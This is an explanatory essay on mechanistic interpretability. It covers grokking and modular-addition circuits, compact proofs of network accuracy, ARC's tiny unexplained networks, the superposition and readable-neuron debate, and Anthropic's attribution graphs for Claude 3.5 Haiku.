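Many procedures produce correct sums, so Nanda and colleagues had to show that the network uses this one. They found that the weights representing the inputs have sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network makes significant use of only five. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The formula for the scores accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million outputs, one for each combination of two inputs and a candidate answer.

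They then replaced parts of the network with their formulas. Replacing the 433 neurons raised the error by 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the error much larger, but keeping only those five reduced it by 70 per cent, so the explanation apparently left out mostly noise. When they removed the ten patterns of neuron activity that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than random guessing. Thompson and Layzell's analysis of the evolved circuit never reached this stage.

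The explanation also helped with a puzzle about training. The network soon answered all its training examples correctly but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on those pairs rose quite suddenly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

To see what happened in the meantime, Nanda and colleagues tracked two quantities during training, called progress measures. One was the network's error when it could use only the five frequencies. The other was its error on the training examples when it could use everything except those frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the examples and made no use of the five frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it came to depend on them more and more, although its accuracy on the other pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight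 decay, a training setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, removed what was left of the memorised answers.

Someone who tested only the outputs would have seen no progress for thousands of passes, then a sudden jump. This is good evidence that looking inside a network can reveal a change before tests do. However, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and they needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to track.

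A computer can try all 12,769 pairs in moments, so nobody needs the explanation in order to trust this particular network. The explanation matters because people recovered an algorithm from weights that no person had chosen. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Andrey Gromov constructed a solution for a simpler kind of network mathematically, without training, with each neuron following a wave of a single frequency.

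### The Clock, the Pizza and attempts to unify them

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that they did not all use the same method. The researchers called the method described above "the Clock" and a different one "the Pizza".

The difference seemed to depend on attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different places in its input. The network calculates how much each input should count and adds the inputs in those proportions. Because the proportions depend on the inputs, attention can multiply one input by another, as the Clock's identities require. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the proportions so that they no longer depended on the inputs, training produced the Pizza.

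The Pizza algorithm starts with the same circles but takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3, which add up to 4, lies in the direction of 2. So does the point halfway between 0 and 4, though it is nearer the centre. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4 modulo 12, but their halfway point lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. The halfway points for all pairs with this sum are on one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the sum by finding the line nearest to the halfway point, which amounts to finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices.

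To treat opposite slices alike, the network needs only absolute values, and neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can easily supply these. The score is:

score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are. In the modulo 5 example, 3 + 4 gives a first factor of 0.81, so the correct answer scores 0.81 and the next-best answers score 0.25. For 0 + 2, which has the same answer, the scores are only 0.31 and 0.10. The method fails completely for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

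To test this account, Zhong and colleagues isolated individual circles in a network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs, and the Clock formula 75 per cent. The network gave the correct answer 33 per cent of the time with one circle and 91 per cent with three. It also had three more circles, each paired with one of the first three, so that numbers nearly opposite each other on an original circle were close together on its partner. With all six circles, the network gave the correct answer every time.

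Zhong and colleagues then varied how much ordinary attention the networks could use, and found a fairly sharp switch from the Pizza to the Clock as the amount increased. But this comparison covers only networks that place their inputs on circles. Of the one-layer transformers that learned to add perfectly, 34 per cent met the researchers' strict criterion for this, as did 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left these for later study.

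McCracken and colleagues argued that the known methods are versions of a single one, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency provides similar but less exact information. A neuron becomes active when the answer is in a certain group of numbers close together on its circle, and the information from several circles combined identifies one answer. This works even modulo 59 or 113, which are prime and so can't be split into smaller factors that would give exact remainders.

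The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that four frequencies picked at random modulo 113 have at least an even chance of putting the correct answer ahead of every other by a tenth of the maximum score. Twelve are enough modulo a million. The number of frequencies grew about this slowly in experiments with many different moduli. However, McCracken and colleagues could not explain why the simplest one-layer networks use every available frequency, while those with an extra layer or a trainable representation of the inputs use only a handful.

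In a later paper by several of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared the numbers going into the neurons of a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had published. Both networks added the positions of the two inputs together, as the Pizza algorithm does. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

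If they are right, the usual explanation of this much-studied kind of network is wrong about an intermediate step. The replacement experiments of Nanda and colleagues supported their formulas for the neurons' activity and the final scores, but gave weaker evidence about how attention and the neurons produce them. However, Zhong and colleagues did measure a real difference in the outputs, since the scores of their Pizza network depended much more on the distance between the two inputs. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include.

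It was also unclear how hundreds of neurons work together. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a two-layer network without attention that adds modulo 23. Each neuron gives a distorted signal, but the neurons that share a frequency are spread evenly around its circle, so when their signals are added, the distortions largely cancel and the correct answer scores highest. He and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of training, that each neuron comes to be dominated by whichever frequency happens to start out strongest and best aligned. Random starting weights are presumably also why Nanda's network used frequencies such as 14 and 35.

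Researchers are still working out why training finds sines and cosines. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find them just because they can represent modular addition, and tries to derive them from statistics of the training examples.

### Using an explanation to prove a network's accuracy

These disputes would be easier to settle if people could score an explanation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the network's real one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

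Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from different random weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had attention but none of the neurons described in the first section, and they were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. They all worked in much the same way. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much influence as the number one below it, so 50 has about 450 times as much influence as 45. The network then copies the number with the most influence into its answer.

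The simplest proof is to run the network on each of the 16.8 million possible lists, without using any of the above. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

A better proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network answers correctly on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, it must also answer correctly on the more varied lists built from the same numbers. The explanation also shows that the order of the numbers hardly matters, which reduces the work further. Even shorter proofs use the finding that a number's influence depends almost entirely on its size, and treat all sufficiently small numbers together.

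| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average over the 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of the errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantee falls from one row to the next because the proofs account for less of what the networks do, not because the networks get worse. A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. If part of the network shifts the scores slightly in a way nobody has described, the proof must allow for it always shifting them towards the wrong answer. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, which suggests that the guarantee does measure how good an explanation is.

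Small errors caused the most trouble. The network multiplies several tables of weights together to work out how much influence each number gets, and the result is very close to a much simpler table, which Gross and colleagues could use in a proof. But when they simplified each of the original tables separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. The errors do not build up like this in the actual network, but the researchers had no short explanation for why, and they suspect that in many cases none exists.

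This is a problem for Flint's plan to vouch for a sorting network by recovering a program from it. Finding the largest of four numbers is much easier than sorting, but even with a good account of how the network does this, the shorter proofs lowered the guaranteed accuracy by several percentage points or more. Flint's example allows no mistakes.

### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety and helped fund the work on compact proofs, has looked for the point at which full explanations stop being possible. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, each with between 8 and 1,408 weights. By comparison, Nanda's network has more than 200,000.

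ARC counts an explanation as good if people can use it to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on examples. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one obtained by random sampling with the same amount of computing. For instance, running a network on 10,000 random lists typically gives its accuracy to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

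ARC has a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, the surprise in all the facts about the weights that had to be checked for the explanation because they could not be predicted, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. The total should be no greater than the amount of selection that went into training the network. An explanation that is just a huge list of separate facts fails, even if they are all true.

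The networks ARC has studied most have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time, and each neuron's new value depends on the latest number and the neurons' previous values.

| Weights | Neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Result of ARC's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | explained |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less explained |
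| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | not explained |

ARC's analysis of the 10-weight network led to an improved version that is always correct and whose weights are all 1 or −1. In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. Suppose the list is 3, 1. After the first number, the two neurons hold 3 and 0. After the second, the first neuron computes −3 + 1 = −2, which becomes 0, and the other computes 3 − 1 = 2. A positive value in the second neuron means the second number is smaller. If the list is 1, 3, the first neuron ends up with 2 and the second with 0.

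The weights match less exactly in the trained version. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, and the network applies a fixed linear formula in each. Its answer is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, it multiplies the two inputs by numbers that differ by about one part in 2,000, so it goes wrong only when the inputs are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation involved about 40 bits of surprise, plausibly the amount that training had to supply.

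The 32-weight network already has too many regions for such a list to be a satisfying explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions, and got an estimate roughly as efficient as sampling. It also built a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

ARC made some progress in understanding the 432-weight network. One neuron holds approximately the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, or zero if it doesn't. The network adds these two values at the next step to update the maximum. A third neuron holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Two more track the largest number excluding one particular recent number, which helps to find the second largest. ARC extended this idea to design a 22-neuron network that is right 99 per cent of the time.

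That left eleven of the trained network's sixteen neurons, most of which have strong connections to many others. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design, and its descriptions were approximations whose errors it had not worked out. ARC knows a good way to do the task and some of what the trained network does, but it cannot derive the 95.3 per cent from the weights.

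Having few weights did not make the 432-weight network much easier to understand, because the number of cases depends on how the neurons interact. Each of its sixteen neurons can be at zero or above it after each of the ten numbers, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, though many cannot occur. There are too many to check one by one, so an explanation has to find groups of neurons that people can study separately. In Nanda's network, most neurons fall into five groups, one for each frequency, and the task has a regular structure that mathematicians had studied for centuries. That network is nearly decomposable by Simon's standard, but most of the 432-weight network is not, as far as anyone has found.

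Small size may even have made the network harder to explain, since in a larger network each part can have a separate function. ARC's tidy solution needed 22 neurons, but the trained network had only 16. McCracken and colleagues saw a related effect in modular addition, where neurons in narrow networks often mixed a second frequency with their main one, and did so less as the layers got wider.

The standard is also much stricter than the one Nanda and colleagues set themselves, and stricter than most purposes require. Sampling is a quick and reliable way to measure how often the 432-weight network is right, but it is much less useful for very rare failures like the Pentium's division errors. ARC hopes that estimates based on the weights will eventually reveal such failures, and is looking for ways for computers to produce these estimates, whether or not a person could follow the reasoning.

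*Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still called such networks "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" and proposed matching sampling as a practical intermediate target. Flint's claim that people cannot divide the products of search into describable parts is therefore too strong for the modular addition network, but it describes most of the 432-weight network fairly well.

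ARC argues that fully understanding a large language model requires first being able to explain networks like these, since language models can easily do the same tasks. That is reasonable for full understanding, but researchers might still learn something useful about a large model's parts without meeting this requirement. If extra room does make neurons tidier, some of those parts could be easier to interpret than the neurons of a very small network.

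## Whether the neurons of large networks can be read one by one

A large language model can have more than a million neurons. Understanding it by going through them one by one, as researchers did with the networks that add, works only if most neurons have a job that can be described in a short phrase. From about 2020 many researchers thought that most did not, largely because of what they had seen in one image model. In October 2026 one of the people who had spread this view argued that it was a mistake.

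### A neuron for cats and cars

Engineers at Google built InceptionV1 in 2014 to sort photographs into a thousand categories, and it became a standard subject for researchers who study the insides of networks. They found neurons with clear roles in its early layers, such as detectors for curves at particular angles, but the deeper layers looked disordered. The most famous example was neuron 55 in a layer called 4e, which responded strongly to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made it well known in a 2020 article called *Zoom In*.

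Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a person watching only that neuron cannot tell which one is in the image. The network can usually distinguish them, so other neurons must carry the missing information.

*Zoom In* also traced the connections from a neuron that detects cars to neurons in the next layer, most of which seemed to detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing information about cars in these neurons, in a pattern that later layers could read back.

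### How two neurons can store three features

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a cat in a picture.

Suppose that two neurons have to record whether a photograph shows a cat, a violin or a car. With one neuron for each feature there would be no room for the third, but a network could use these patterns:

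| In the photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 now responds to cats and cars, and would puzzle anyone who looked at it alone. Three neurons in the next layer can still separate the features, if n₁ and n₂ are the outputs of the first two:

cat = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

violin = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

car = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

For a car, these come to 0, 0 and 1. When a cat and a violin appear together, their patterns add up to 1 and 1, and the next layer wrongly detects a car. If hardly any photographs show a cat with a violin, this mistake does little harm, and the network has gained a third feature.

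A layer can store more features than it has neurons, and a wide layer has much more room to do so. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron, and two features interfere less when their directions are closer to a right angle. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, at most 1,000 directions can all be at right angles to one another. But two random directions there typically overlap by only about 3 per cent, so a network that can tolerate some noise could store far more than 1,000 features.

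If networks work like this, cats share a neuron with cars rather than teapots more or less by accident, so we can't learn much by asking what the things that share a neuron have in common.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers therefore gave up reading neurons directly and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to undo the overlap. It takes the activity of one layer and rewrites it as a combination of features from a long list, often many times longer than the number of neurons. Each feature has a strength and a direction:

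strength of a feature = max(0, weighted sum of the layer's activity + a constant)

reconstruction = strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

Training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce this quantity:

(activity − reconstruction)² + λ × (sum of all the strengths)

The first term favors an accurate copy. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example above, an autoencoder could describe the car's pattern, 1 and 1, as a cat plus a violin, with strengths that add up to 2. If it has a third feature whose direction lies diagonally between the other two, a strength of 1.41 is enough (if every direction has length 1). Training therefore favors giving the car its own feature. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that switch it on.

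To measure how much an autoencoder misses, researchers can replace the original activity with its reconstruction and let the language model carry on from there. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the resulting model predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. That is the loss from replacing one layer, and tracing a computation through several layers means replacing several. The loss had been easy to overlook because the raw increase in prediction error looks small, but Bushnaq pointed out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, since the last improvements in training take the most computing. Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, replied that the conversion into computing is hard to do well, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors.

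Sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations even of networks that have learned nothing because their weights are still random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Heap and colleagues (2025) that found this, and compares the result to a 2009 brain-scanning study. Researchers in that study showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations, and the standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. A likely reason for the autoencoder result is that even a random network produces similar activity for similar texts. A feature may fire on passages about cooking and get an accurate label, but the label then describes the passages, not anything the network has learned.

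The features of trained networks may still be real. The salmon problem only means that a sensible-looking label is weak evidence by itself, whether it is for an autoencoder's feature or a neuron. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had by then moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards specific safety problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

### Cammarata's second look at InceptionV1

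In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, took back much of what he had helped to establish. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence, and that a network's own neurons are the readable parts they had been looking for. He calls this a working hypothesis.

Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron detects V shapes. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes how he reached this conclusion. Researchers had judged neurons partly by generating pictures that excite them. A program keeps the network's weights fixed and gradually changes a picture's pixels until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 had seen so many cats and dogs in training that whiskers and fur appeared in these pictures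 even when the neuron detected something else. Cammarata's team made the generated pictures activate the network more as real photographs do. It also looked for whatever pushes the neuron furthest in the opposite direction. The pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame and the spray from a fireboat all excited the cat and car neuron, while round things had the opposite effect.

This reading makes predictions that "cats and cars" does not, because nobody would expect a cat-and-car neuron to respond to a flame. It also suggests that whether a neuron makes sense depends heavily on the observer's concepts. A neuron for whales and bats looks confused to someone who has never heard of mammals. But an ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so a reading of this kind is convincing only if it also holds for pictures nobody used to arrive at it.

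Cammarata reinterprets the car among the dogs in much the same way. The supposed dog neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as 雷峰网 reports, and the signal from the car detector passes through them on its way to the parts of the network that recognise cars and dogs. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads the pattern that he and Olah had taken for a hidden car. He says he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. If he is right, some of the best-known evidence for superposition in a real image model was misinterpreted, but superposition could still happen.

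He explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern starts to detect related ones, like a branch growing smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected two unrelated patterns.

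This idea could explain too much, because enough steps can connect any two things. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things in general, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. The explanation is informative only if somebody watches the neuron during training and sees each offshoot grow out of an earlier one. Cammarata says that he has done this, including with the least readable neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and that each time they spread to things related to what they already responded to. Even then, predicting when a neuron will fire requires knowing all its offshoots.

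Cammarata's strongest result concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no readable neurons. He attributes this to faults in the network's architecture that engineers later fixed for other reasons. He trained a version of the same size on the same photographs, with those faults fixed, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly readable too. A single neuron responded to many kinds of car in the small versions, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

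Superposition predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated things together. Cammarata tested this by cutting one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The ten neurons were readable but less specific. One, for curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. In some of the small networks in the last section, by contrast, neurons in narrow layers often mixed two frequencies. An image model can perhaps work with less specific curve detectors, but addition modulo 113 requires an exact answer.

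### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The evidence for language models, which matter more for the dispute, is more preliminary. Cammarata's team audited Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has about 1.6 million neurons. Its neurons can output positive or negative numbers, which often mean different things, so the team judged each neuron's two "poles" separately. It estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

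He contrasts this with two figures from 2023. Anthropic had people rate the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Cammarata himself had started a project that used GPT-4 to briefly describe every neuron in the older model GPT-2. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable.

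The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that neurons became fifty times more readable in three years. In the OpenAI project, a description had to account for at least half of the variation in a neuron's activity, weak responses included. In the 2026 audit, a neuron had to have one main job, which is an easier test to pass. The models and tools also differed. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated jobs until his team noticed that it was often predicting that the word "boat" would come next. The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding words.

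Cammarata acknowledges how much the percentages depend on thresholds. The *Titanic* neuron also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor has to decide how weak a response still counts. Another auditor might treat the same idiom in two languages as two things. In the smaller samples he examined more closely, considering only strong responses, he estimates that closer to 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He was reluctant to give a single score, but did so because early readers felt lost without one.

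### What a label can predict

A month later, five researchers at Goodfire, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activity in the chosen groups, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on strong responses, which are also the easiest to describe.

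They then tested the descriptions, which AI agents had written. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the second model had to predict how strongly a neuron would respond to each word. When the researchers removed a neuron and put these predictions in its place, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, though only for strong responses. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion pieces of text. These results are better evidence than a plausible label. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

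Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron contributes when it fires, whereas nearly all earlier work had studied what makes it fire. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. When a neuron fires, it adds its own fixed pattern to this list, with varying strength. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 responds both to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the answer "John", a word that an automatic description of its inputs did not mention. Across the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

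In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their labels and contributions and used them to change how models behave. This worked about as well as methods that need special training. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. So the labels are good enough to help people change a model on purpose, at least in some ways.

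How far these results generalize depends on the texts used to obtain them. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks, or patterns that appear in a prompt but not in the model's training data. People most need explanations in these cases, because they can often guess what a model will do with ordinary text by reading the prompt.

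The right label for a neuron may also depend on how strongly it fires. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single pattern that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths when added to the model's activity. Hewitt searched for a pattern with exactly this effect, so the result shows that a model can use a direction this way, not that models usually do. It is still a reason for caution about sparse autoencoders, which rest on the assumption that a concept is a direction, and about giving a neuron's contribution one name, which relies on a similar assumption.

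### Where superposition may still be

Readable neurons and superposition can exist in the same model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that models overlap their features in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much noise and the stream needs compression far more. In Qwen3-32B, for example, all 1.6 million neurons write to a residual stream of only 5,120 numbers.

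Crowding in the stream makes a network hard to understand even if every neuron has a clear label. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still treats neurons as polysemantic but focuses mainly on connections. Since all the parts of a model communicate through one narrow channel, the weights can imply a strong link between two parts that are never active together. Someone who drew a diagram of the model by following the largest weights would include many links that do nothing useful, even if they knew what every part was for.

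### How 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent can both be sincere

Some researchers greeted Cammarata's essay as a great moment in the history of science. Others were much less enthusiastic, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which could not fully explain a network with 432 weights, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. He also objected that it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*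 (2026).

Potts's remark was fairer to the essay, which had promised its technical evidence for later, than to the measurements that followed. Hilton's objection does not depend on those measurements, because Hilton's figure and Cammarata's describe different things. Cammarata's 90 per cent is the share of neuron poles whose main function somebody can name. Hilton's 0.01 per cent is a rough judgement of how much of a model's computation anyone can explain. There is no agreed way to measure how much can be explained, so Hilton's exact figure should not be taken too seriously, but the true share could be tiny even if somebody could name the main function of every neuron pole.

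The network that adds modulo 113, for example, has only one task, and the right answers are known. Researchers had formulas for most of its neurons, which are far more exact than labels, but they still went on to dispute how such networks combine the two numbers.

In a large model, much more is left to explain after the labelling. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B has about 15,000 weights. People can learn from the label "*Titanic*" which texts excite the neuron, but not how its weights pick out those texts or what later neurons do with the result. Nearly a quarter of the model's weights belong to no neuron, and most of these are in attention. The 2 to 4 per cent of poles that nobody understands yet would number between 65,000 and 130,000.

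Even when neurons have clear labels, explaining a prediction means combining many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the rise in prediction error within the 2.9 per cent that Tigges and colleagues had found. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one label a second, reading the labels for a single token in the largest model would take more than three days.

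That figure is for keeping nearly all of a model's ability on every kind of text. Most of those neurons presumably matter very little to any particular answer, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that a small set of neurons can faithfully reproduce a model's behaviour on a given task. Cammarata accepts that some readers took his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much depends on combinations of neurons. The group at inneratom-ai plans to test his 90 per cent figure with a labelling study. A more informative test would be to use the labels to follow one computation from question to answer, and to predict how altering a neuron along the way would change the answer.

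## Tracing how a language model reaches an answer

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method for following a single computation through a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

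### Building an attribution graph

The researchers first built a more readable substitute for Haiku's neurons, because they thought that most neurons did several unrelated jobs, a view that Cammarata has since disputed. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input. It has 30 million features, but as with a sparse autoencoder, training penalised the use of many at once, so on average only 235 are active for each token. The transcoder imitates a step of the computation, whereas an autoencoder only redescribes the model's activity at one point. The researchers could therefore replace the neurons with the transcoder and see which features influence which others.

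The features do not copy the neurons perfectly. For each prompt, the researchers therefore calculate what the copy gets wrong and add it back as a correction, called an error node. They also take the attention proportions from Haiku's own run on that prompt and keep them fixed. With these additions, the substitute gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes simple arithmetic:

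contribution of A to B = activity of feature A × weight from A to B

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the possible next tokens.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program estimates how much each feature affects the answer along every route and removes the least important features. It converts the contributions into shares, multiplies the shares along each route, and adds up the routes. If feature A supplies 40 per cent of the input to feature B, and B supplies half of the input to the answer's score, that route carries 20 per cent. This pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the features but loses only about a fifth of what the graph explains. Hundreds of features can still remain, and the researchers group those with related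 meanings by hand.

The graph describes the substitute, which might reach the same answer as Haiku in a different way. The last step is therefore to change something inside Haiku itself and check whether the effect matches the graph.

For example, Haiku correctly completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The graph showed features for Dallas feeding features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku was using a shortcut as well. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

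### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku splits this sum into parts that run side by side. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers roughly the size of 36 and 59 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which in turn feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (There is also a path of medium precision, which helps to narrow down the size.)

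The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the network needs such a step. A feature adds up its inputs before applying its rule. If f(1, 4) is the total input that it gets from the numbers 1 and 4, then:

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature is active whenever this total is above zero, and it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The left side is then positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too, and the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No single feature can recognise every pair that adds up to 5 directly from the two numbers, so the network has to recognise particular pairs first.

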